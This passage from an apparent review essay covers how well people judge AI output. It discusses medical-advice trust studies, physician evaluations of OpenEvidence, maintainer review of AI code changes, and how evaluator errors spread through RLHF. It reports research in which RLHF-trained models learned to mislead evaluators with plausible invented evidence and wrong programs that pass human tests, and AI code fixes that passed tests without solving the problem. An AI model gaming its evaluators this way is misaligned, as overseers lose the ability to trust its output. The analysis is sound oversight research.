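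*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether people's trust follows accuracy. It was later published in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a long-superseded model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate.

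An AI answer counted as high accuracy if no physician called it inaccurate and at most two chose "maybe". By this standard, 56% of the AI answers were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy. The researchers selected 30 of each, plus 30 doctors' answers, and showed each participant ten of these 90, chosen at random.

In the first experiment, 98 people judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

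Another 96 people judged the answers without any information about the source. They said whether each answer was valid and rated the other qualities from 1 to 5:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
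| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' for validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy ones scored about the same as the doctors' on all three. Participants were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three kinds of answer.

If the low-accuracy answers are treated as faulty, these readers had a false positive rate of 87%, meaning that they accepted 87% of the faulty answers. Their approval therefore says very little about accuracy. Before anyone reads it, an AI answer from the original set has a 56% chance of being in the high-accuracy group. If a reader calls it valid, the chance becomes

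(0.56 × 0.95) / (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) ≈ 0.58

A rejection is more informative because it lowers the chance to about 33%, but readers with these habits would reject fewer than one AI answer in ten.

The participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, although the three kinds did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how a drainage tube removes the air. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The two answers conflict, and a reader with no medical knowledge has little basis for choosing between them except how they are written.

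### How reliable the accuracy labels are

The 87% figure depends on the physicians' labels, which have two weaknesses. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" went into the low-accuracy group, so some answers in that group may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher.

Shekar and colleagues tested this by asking three of the four physicians to rate the doctors' answers as well, while six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source. The blinded physicians found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness between the AI's answers and the doctors'. The three who knew the source rated the AI's answers significantly lower on all three measures. Knowing the source is a likelier explanation than a difference in strictness between the two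 groups, because stricter raters would have marked down both sets.

Some AI answers may therefore have been labeled low-accuracy partly because an AI wrote them, and the public may have been less wrong to trust them than the study suggests. Labels from the blinded physicians would have made a fairer test. The researchers also did not sort the 30 doctors' answers by accuracy, so some of those may have been poor too. Even so, participants barely distinguished the answers physicians accepted from those physicians doubted.

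The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patients. Someone with the symptoms might read more carefully or be more eager to believe a reassuring answer. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but nothing in the study suggests that patients would be better at spotting the ones that remain.

A third experiment, with 100 people, tested attribution labels. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them, but the label had no clear effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. Labels otherwise made little difference.

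### Two opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence

Physicians can notice mistakes that the public cannot, but their verdicts depend heavily on how a study is set up. In 2026 two groups of researchers asked physicians to compare OpenEvidence with general-purpose AI models without knowing which system wrote each answer. One group found the general models were better, and the other found OpenEvidence was. Neither included answers by human doctors, so the studies test the consistency of expert judgment, not whether AI matches physicians.

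Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published the first study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Their original version relied on public test questions and an AI grader. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that an OpenAI model was grading another OpenAI model on a benchmark OpenAI had built, with no physicians to check the result. The researchers then added a blinded evaluation by physicians.

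Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, carried out the second. The two evaluations differed in nearly every respect:

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from clinicians using a GPT chatbot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system | 620 from physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Judges | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
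| Method | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Compared two answers |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, no later than February 2026 | Programming interface, June 2026 |

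In the *Nature Medicine* study, the three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the specialized tools. The free AI summaries in Google's search results scored 3.27, slightly above OpenEvidence.

Feng and colleagues measured the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. OpenEvidence led by 25 points for accuracy, 39 for source quality and between 26 and 31 for the other three criteria. No general model had a clear lead on any of the five criteria.

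These figures can seem more decisive than they are, because physicians saw no real difference in accuracy between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 in 40% of comparisons. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% and less accurate in about 15%. When the researchers counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to under 10 points.

### Where the disagreement could come from

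Each winner had an advantage because it was tested on questions from its own kind of user. Clinicians may ask different questions of a general chatbot than of a tool that looks up medical evidence. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. OpenEvidence still led on those questions, though its lead in accuracy was 14 points instead of 25.

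Newer models do not fully explain the reversal either, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored highest in the first, but in the second, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 41% of their comparisons and Gemini more accurate in a smaller share. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but this is hard to check because Feng and colleagues report that no version number was available for the system they tested.

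The choice of criteria probably matters a great deal. OpenEvidence's worst score in the *Nature Medicine* study was 2.84 for clarity, which Feng and colleagues did not ask about. If the overall score is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so clarity accounts for a large part of its deficit. Feng and colleagues asked instead about source quality, where OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, and about ease of verification. They also displayed every answer in the same format, while Vishwanath and colleagues kept each system's own formatting and length because clinicians would see these in practice. Both choices are reasonable, but only the second lets a system's own formatting affect its scores.

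The studies' results on correctness are closer than their headlines suggest. Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to that of the other systems, while Feng and colleagues found it moderately ahead, with many ties. Their results on completeness are harder to reconcile. Missing content was the most common complaint about OpenEvidence in the first study, but OpenEvidence led by 31 points for completeness in the second.

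Length explains some of the completeness ratings. Every system in Feng and colleagues' study did better on completeness when it gave the longer answer, much as the law professors favoured longer answers. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on all five criteria. When its answer was longer, it won more comparisons than it lost on completeness and about as many as it lost on accuracy. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answers were shorter.

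Visible citations also seem to affect judgments of accuracy. Two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw citations. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 25 points without citations and 36 with them. Physicians may have used the citations to check the claims, or simply trusted an answer more because it had them. The second possibility is worrying given Ben Shitrit and colleagues' result with invented references. Chance could also account for part of the increase, and the style of the citations may have revealed which system wrote the answer.

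Specialists should be better at noticing errors in their own field, so matching judges to questions is a strength of Feng and colleagues' design. The judges still did not agree very closely. Their kappa, calculated to give credit for near agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 for ease of verification. Agreement on individual answers was also low in the *Nature Medicine* study, at 0.10 to 0.20 on a similar measure. As with the law professors, the judges within each study agreed much more about which systems were generally stronger than about particular answers.

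Both studies also reported statistically significant results, which suggests that similar physicians, given similar questions and the same criteria, would choose the same winner again. Significance mainly addresses chance variation, so it cannot show that the winner would be the same with other physicians, questions or criteria.

### The interests behind the studies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the *Nature Medicine* study and accused its researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest", according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). The company said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by their results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required.

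The second study has a more obvious link to the company. None of its researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It sent its first invitations four days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and they may not be typical.

Feng and colleagues fixed the analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. They also compared physicians who had OpenEvidence accounts with those who did not. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the others, so familiarity may have helped but does not explain the whole result.

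Feng and colleagues' study has the stronger method because of its larger sample, specialist judges and public data, but the company's role is a good reason to repeat it. An independent group could recruit new specialists to judge the published answers and add questions from a neutral source. Until then, a hospital choosing between these tools would learn more from a blinded trial with its own specialists and questions than from either study's headline result.

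### Communication, correctness and patients' health

Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge". The physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers partly support this. The physicians complained of disorganized or confusing writing in 13 OpenEvidence answers and of factual errors in only four, while each general model had one to three factual errors. But they also noted safety-critical omissions in 12 OpenEvidence answers, compared with two to four for each general model, and leaving out a warning is more than a problem of style. These counts are only a rough guide because the comments were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards.

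Even the accuracy ratings are opinions. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study had no answer key and typically spent about two minutes on a comparison. UpToDate, whose clinical AI tool also did badly in the *Nature Medicine* study, complained that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging answers, which is a fair criticism of both studies. Published treatment guidelines could supply such a standard for at least some questions, such as which drugs are unsafe in pregnancy.

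A correct answer also does not guarantee a better result for the patient, because a physician may ignore it. Physicians may also catch bad advice before acting on it. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who uses OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following its every recommendation would be "crazy". Patients may have some protection too, since Shekar's participants said they would be fairly likely to look for more information or see a doctor whichever kind of answer they had read, though a second opinion helps only if it comes in time.

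None of these studies followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, doubts that anyone expects a reference tool to do so by itself. But physicians, including Rodman, also use AI for second opinions on difficult cases, where the purpose is to influence treatment. Measuring that effect would require giving randomly chosen physicians access to a tool and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other physicians' patients.

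## Code changes judged by software maintainers

Programmers can at least check code by running it, whereas physicians who compare two medical answers usually have no quick way to find out which one is right. If a function should return the number of days between two dates, a programmer can give it two dates and look at the result. Researchers can therefore use software to see what expert judgment adds to an objective check, and which problems both miss.

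### How a change gets into a program

Most of the research concerns open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Someone reports a problem, known as an issue. A contributor writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, which describes the change and shows the lines to add and remove. Automated tests run the changed program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the change and merges it into the program, asks for revisions or turns it down.

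Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A change that passes them can still fail on other inputs, break something elsewhere, or make the program harder to modify later. Maintainers care about all of these problems because they have to keep working on the code. Bugs and clumsy style can both count against a change, so maintainers' decisions combine error detection with preference.

### Four maintainers and 296 AI changes

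Benchmarks for coding models have mostly relied on tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers also reviewed such fixes.

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed up to 95 different issues, and all but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged.

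The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might remember an old fix or recognize patterns typical of AI code. The maintainers were to review as they normally would, but without the project's usual automated checks, though they knew that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to ignore missing or poor tests in the changes, and this favoured the AI.

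The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did, after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. The 31 failed changes support this assumption, since they covered 27 issues and the maintainers found a valid fix among them for only one issue.

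METR also converted the scores into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on issues that would take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, and on issues that would take about 8 minutes if it meant the maintainers' approval. Both numbers are rough because the issues in the benchmark do not vary much in length.

### The golden baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human fixes, although their own projects had merged every one of them. Some of their rejections of AI changes must therefore be noise too. METR calls the 68% the golden baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is

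34% / 68% = 50%

The model does half as well as human work already known to be acceptable. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes passed the tests.

Most of the objections to the human fixes were apparently minor. On average, the maintainers rated these fixes about 90% of the way to something they would merge. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, under which a change succeeded if it was rated more than 80% of the way there. The models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

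With only 47 fixes, the baseline is itself uncertain. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.13

The true baseline rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model with an adjusted score of 50% between 42% and 62%. METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The main result holds across this range. The raw and adjusted gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, so the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and grow to about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

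The intervals also do not account for the possibility that other maintainers would have decided differently. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the models did worse on that project or its reviewer was stricter.

Dividing by the baseline allows for maintainers who reject good changes, but not for maintainers who accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. An acceptance rate of 34% would then mean that the share of good changes was

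(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 41%

and not 50%. The 31 failed changes suggest that maintainers rarely accept code that fails its tests. To find out how often they accept a subtler bug, someone would have to plant bugs in otherwise good fixes, which METR did not do.

### Reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests

Maintainers gave a main reason for each change they rejected. Some changes did not properly solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions.

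The mix of reasons for failure varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more fixes that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures but more failures for code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Claude models.

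The functional failures matter most for oversight because the maintainers found them by reading code that had already passed an objective check. Physicians and law professors may well have noticed similar faults, but their studies had no such check for comparison. METR did not independently verify every reported bug, so a few may have been misreadings. Objections to code quality are harder to call right or wrong, although a project's maintainers are the best available judges of its conventions.

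Each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment, so the study was not a fair comparison of AI and people, and METR does not present it as one. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable. The result is a reason not to take a test score of 60% to mean that 60% of the fixes are ready to use.

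### Models from 2026

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its issues and solutions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23% to 80% in eight months.

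OpenAI then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit by AI agents and experienced engineers found about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details that weren't in the task. Others checked too little and passed incomplete fixes, which the engineers considered the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Even for code, the reliability of an "objective" check depends on how well it is written.

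The nearest equivalent to the maintainer study for newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. The maintainers listed what they would require before merging a solution, and tests and an AI grader check each model's change against that list. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and the rest score according to how many of the listed criteria they meet.

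One task asks for a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, so the solution would have passed a test of the program's behaviour. But if someone later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Using the helper for the whole message was an essential requirement, so the solution failed.

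Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest when the benchmark came out in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at a little over 50% on the set of 100. That score means at least half of the model's attempts met every essential requirement, because a model's average score cannot be higher than the share of its attempts that do so.

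The two scores are not strictly comparable because the later one comes from a revised version of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page that the revision gives zero to runs in which the model looked up the solution online. Newer models seem to be much better at writing code that maintainers would accept, but no maintainer read these changes, and a list written in advance covers only the faults its author foresaw. An independent repeat of the blinded study with current models would be more convincing, especially since Cognition sells a coding agent.

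### How closely people review AI changes in practice

METR paid its maintainers to look at every change, but ordinary projects often have nobody to do this. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in fairly popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by AI tools, and people had visibly taken part in the other 16%.

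These figures are less alarming when compared with those for human-written changes. In projects that received both kinds, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of AI changes and 31% of human ones. Human attention therefore seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. Maintainers can also read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, which Duma and colleagues had to count as no review.

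In the same projects, 26% of human comments on AI changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on human changes. Nearly all the other human comments counted as direct review, but so did "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so the counts show little about how closely anyone read the code. Among changes with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI changes and 25% of the human changes.

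Review by AI is still uncommon across GitHub. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified at least one AI review for 8.8% of 2.83 million AI-written pull requests. They could count only reviews with a recognizable signature, and they did not look at human reviews.

### Repeated code and friendly comments

Reviewers may be missing redundancy, which arises when a contributor writes a new function that does the same job as an existing one. The program still works, but if both copies contain a bug, someone may later fix one and overlook the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in *More Code, Less Reuse*.

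Two functions can do the same job with different code, so Huang and colleagues used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between any new function and the code already in the project. The average was 0.287 for AI changes and 0.153 for human ones.

The redundancy score is nearly twice as high, but this does not mean there is twice as much duplicated code. The score uses only the closest match, so it also tends to rise with the number of new functions in a change. All 617 pull requests in this analysis came from one project. AI agents probably did repeat existing code more often there, but the size of the difference in other projects is unknown.

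Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on AI changes were more often neutral or joyful, though also more often sad. Comments on human changes more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that AI code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant, so redundant code builds up unnoticed.

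Their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicated functions, and they measured redundancy in one project but emotions across many. The neutral tone may have other explanations. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, about a quarter of people's comments on AI changes were commands to a tool. If the same is true here, many of the comments will have no emotional content. People may also see little point in getting angry with a program. The classifier was trained on general English and could misread technical discussion.

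### The evidence reviewers say they want

When researchers ask reviewers directly, they sound anything but relaxed about AI code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI changes. Respondents answered the same questions about human and AI changes:

| | Human changes | AI changes |
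|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Block a change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19% | 44% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic as a check | 11% | 21% |

Respondents also said they put a higher priority on running the code themselves when the changes came from AI. They trusted tests less as evidence, partly because an AI may have written the tests too.

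Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI changes were harder to approve, 27% mentioned duplication or needless complexity. One pointed out that duplication is hard to spot when a reviewer sees "just files changed". This is a more convincing explanation for missed redundancy than the reviewers' good mood. The function that the AI should have reused is often in a file that the pull request does not change, and the reviewer sees no sign that they should look there.

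Survey answers describe what people believe they do. Records of actual reviews also show some sign of extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. But the extra rounds could also mean that the AI-written code needed more correction.

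Experiments give mixed results on whether reviewers are more careful when they know if a person or an AI wrote the code. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a test in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a suggested revision labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

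Tang and colleagues got a different result in a 2024 laboratory study with 28 participants. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the participants could not reliably recognize AI code without help. Rahman and colleagues add that those who knew the source checked the code more in some ways and were partly better at repairing it. Labeling code can be useful if the label prompts checks that find real faults, whereas a label on a short story mostly biases the reader.

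### Faults that come to light after merging

Merge rates are a poor guide to the quality of AI code changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists studies in which maintainers accepted AI changes less often than human ones, and others in which they accepted changes from some AI agents more often. Tracking code after it is merged is more informative.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged AI changes and compares them with human changes in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of AI changes would. The projects did not assign work to people and AI agents at random, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

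When they were merged, the AI changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. The clearest warning sign within a project was the number of steps in which the contributor had built the change. A very thorough reader might have seen some of these faults, but reviewers had little way of knowing which changes deserved that effort. Human changes needed later fixes too, so this weakness of code review is not specific to AI.

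Speed is especially hard to judge by reading code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to make a program faster. When the researchers timed the programs on the main task, nine of the changes had no significant benefit or made the program slower. The maintainers could have found this out by timing the program before and after each change.

Nearly half of the 30 changes also altered what the program did on inputs that their tests never tried. More tests would catch some of these cases, but only a formal proof can cover every possible input. Most of the tests that came with the changes were weak evidence because they also passed on the old code. Lu and colleagues guard against this by requiring a model's new tests to fail on the original program.

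Running the program on the day of the merge would not reveal every fault. A duplicated function can cause no trouble until someone fixes a bug in only one of the copies, and the split warning message prints correctly until someone redirects the helper. A maintainer who knows the project can foresee these problems, which a test of current behaviour cannot detect, but only by looking beyond the changed lines.

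## What training does with evaluators' errors

A maintainer who overlooks a duplicated function makes one program slightly worse. If the same person overlooks it while labeling training data, a model trained on those labels may duplicate functions in thousands of programs. Random mistakes mostly average out before they reach the model, but training can turn a mild preference shared by evaluators into a strong one.

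### Random errors

Suppose evaluators would choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve used in RLHF. Now suppose that each label has a probability ε of flipping, because people lose concentration or click the wrong button. A ends up with the label "preferred" if evaluators favour it and the label does not flip, or if they favour B and the label does flip:

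P(A preferred) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(σ(Δ) − 1/2)

If each label is flipped with probability ε, every win probability's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. If answer A is one point better than answer B and 40% of labels flip, A wins about 55% of comparisons instead of 73%. A reward model fitted to these labels would underestimate the gap between the answers but still rank A higher. The ranking of every pair stays the same as long as ε is below 1/2.

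Random errors do increase the number of labels a developer needs. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the margin over 50% shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the same difference takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

Agreement between evaluators gives a rough estimate of how many more comparisons training needs in practice because of their errors. If each pair had one right answer and all disagreements came from independent errors, training would need 1/(2a − 1) times as many comparisons, where a is the share of pairs on which two evaluators agree. That would be 2.2 times as many for InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time, and 10 times as many for the general readers of literary prose, who agreed on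 about 55% of pairs. A company that can collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons could manage either increase.

Experiments also suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the results still followed the trend found with clean labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy.

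### Errors that evaluators share

This calculation is reassuring only if ε stays below 1/2 for every kind of pair. Suppose that in some pairs the wrong answer reads better, and evaluators favour it so often that ε is effectively 0.55. The factor 1 − 2ε is then −0.1, which reverses the order of the answers. More judgments would reinforce the mistake, as with the poetry readers.

Majority votes behave the same way. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such judges it is almost never right.

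A developer who looks only at average accuracy can miss this problem. Suppose judges are right 76% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 45% of the time on the rest, where the faults are well hidden. Their overall accuracy is about 70%. A majority vote of 101 judges raises it to about 83%, but lowers accuracy on the pairs with hidden faults from 45% to 16%.

### Selecting for what evaluators can see

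The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is

r = q + b·s

where q is the quality that evaluators can see, s is style, and b is how much style sways them. Let q and s be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_s. The score then has a standard deviation of √(σ_q² + b²σ_s²), and the best of n answers beats the average score by some number c of these standard deviations. For n = 16, c is about 1.77.

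Only part of that lead comes from quality. On average, quality accounts for a fraction σ_q²/(σ_q² + b²σ_s²) of it, so the quality gain is

c × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + b²σ_s²)

A perfect judge, who ignored style, would gain c × σ_q. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the possible gain that real judges capture:

σ_q / √(σ_q² + b²σ_s²)

The table shows the gains in quality and style when a developer picks the best of 16 answers, each measured in its own standard deviations.

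| Spread of visible quality compared with b·s | Share of the perfect judge's gain | Quality gain | Style gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as large | 98% | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| Equal | 71% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One fifth as large | 20% | 0.35 | 1.73 |

The judges favor style equally in every row, and only the amount by which the answers visibly differ in quality changes. Judges with a weakness for style still pick good answers when a model's answers range from terrible to excellent, but they pick mostly on style once all the answers look competent. Faults that nobody can see do not affect the score, so selection does not remove them.

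In this model, selecting harder never lowers quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses the same situation, with independent noise in place of style, and reaches the same conclusion. But in its experiments the true reward did not always rise with the score, so either the noise was not this simple or something else also affected the true reward.

Style and quality may trade off. For example, an honest "I'm not sure" may improve an answer but make it read worse. If q and s have a correlation of ρ, selection lowers quality whenever ρ is below −σ_q/(b·σ_s). In the table's last row, this threshold is −0.2, so even a weak trade-off can make the chosen answers worse than average.

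RLHF adjusts the model instead of picking from a batch of answers, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that both methods make a trait more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model could already give. For an idealized form of RLHF, the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that had the trait before training, so a model that almost never shows the trait will hardly change.

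### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether this happens with real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks with answer keys, and had people judge the models' work before and after this training.

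In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the work came from before or after RLHF.

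Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work accepted, before and after | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
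|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models at either task, but people approved of their work more often. The false positive rate, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, rose by up to 24.1 percentage points for reading and by 18.3 for programming. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

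Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the models' output had changed. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and it could start an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. Incorrect programs had become harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier ones typically failed the first test.

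When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less. This control suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than RLHF in general.

The reading results apply to evaluators who can only spot-check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read carefully in the three minutes allowed. People with an hour might have done much better.

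### What the models could not see

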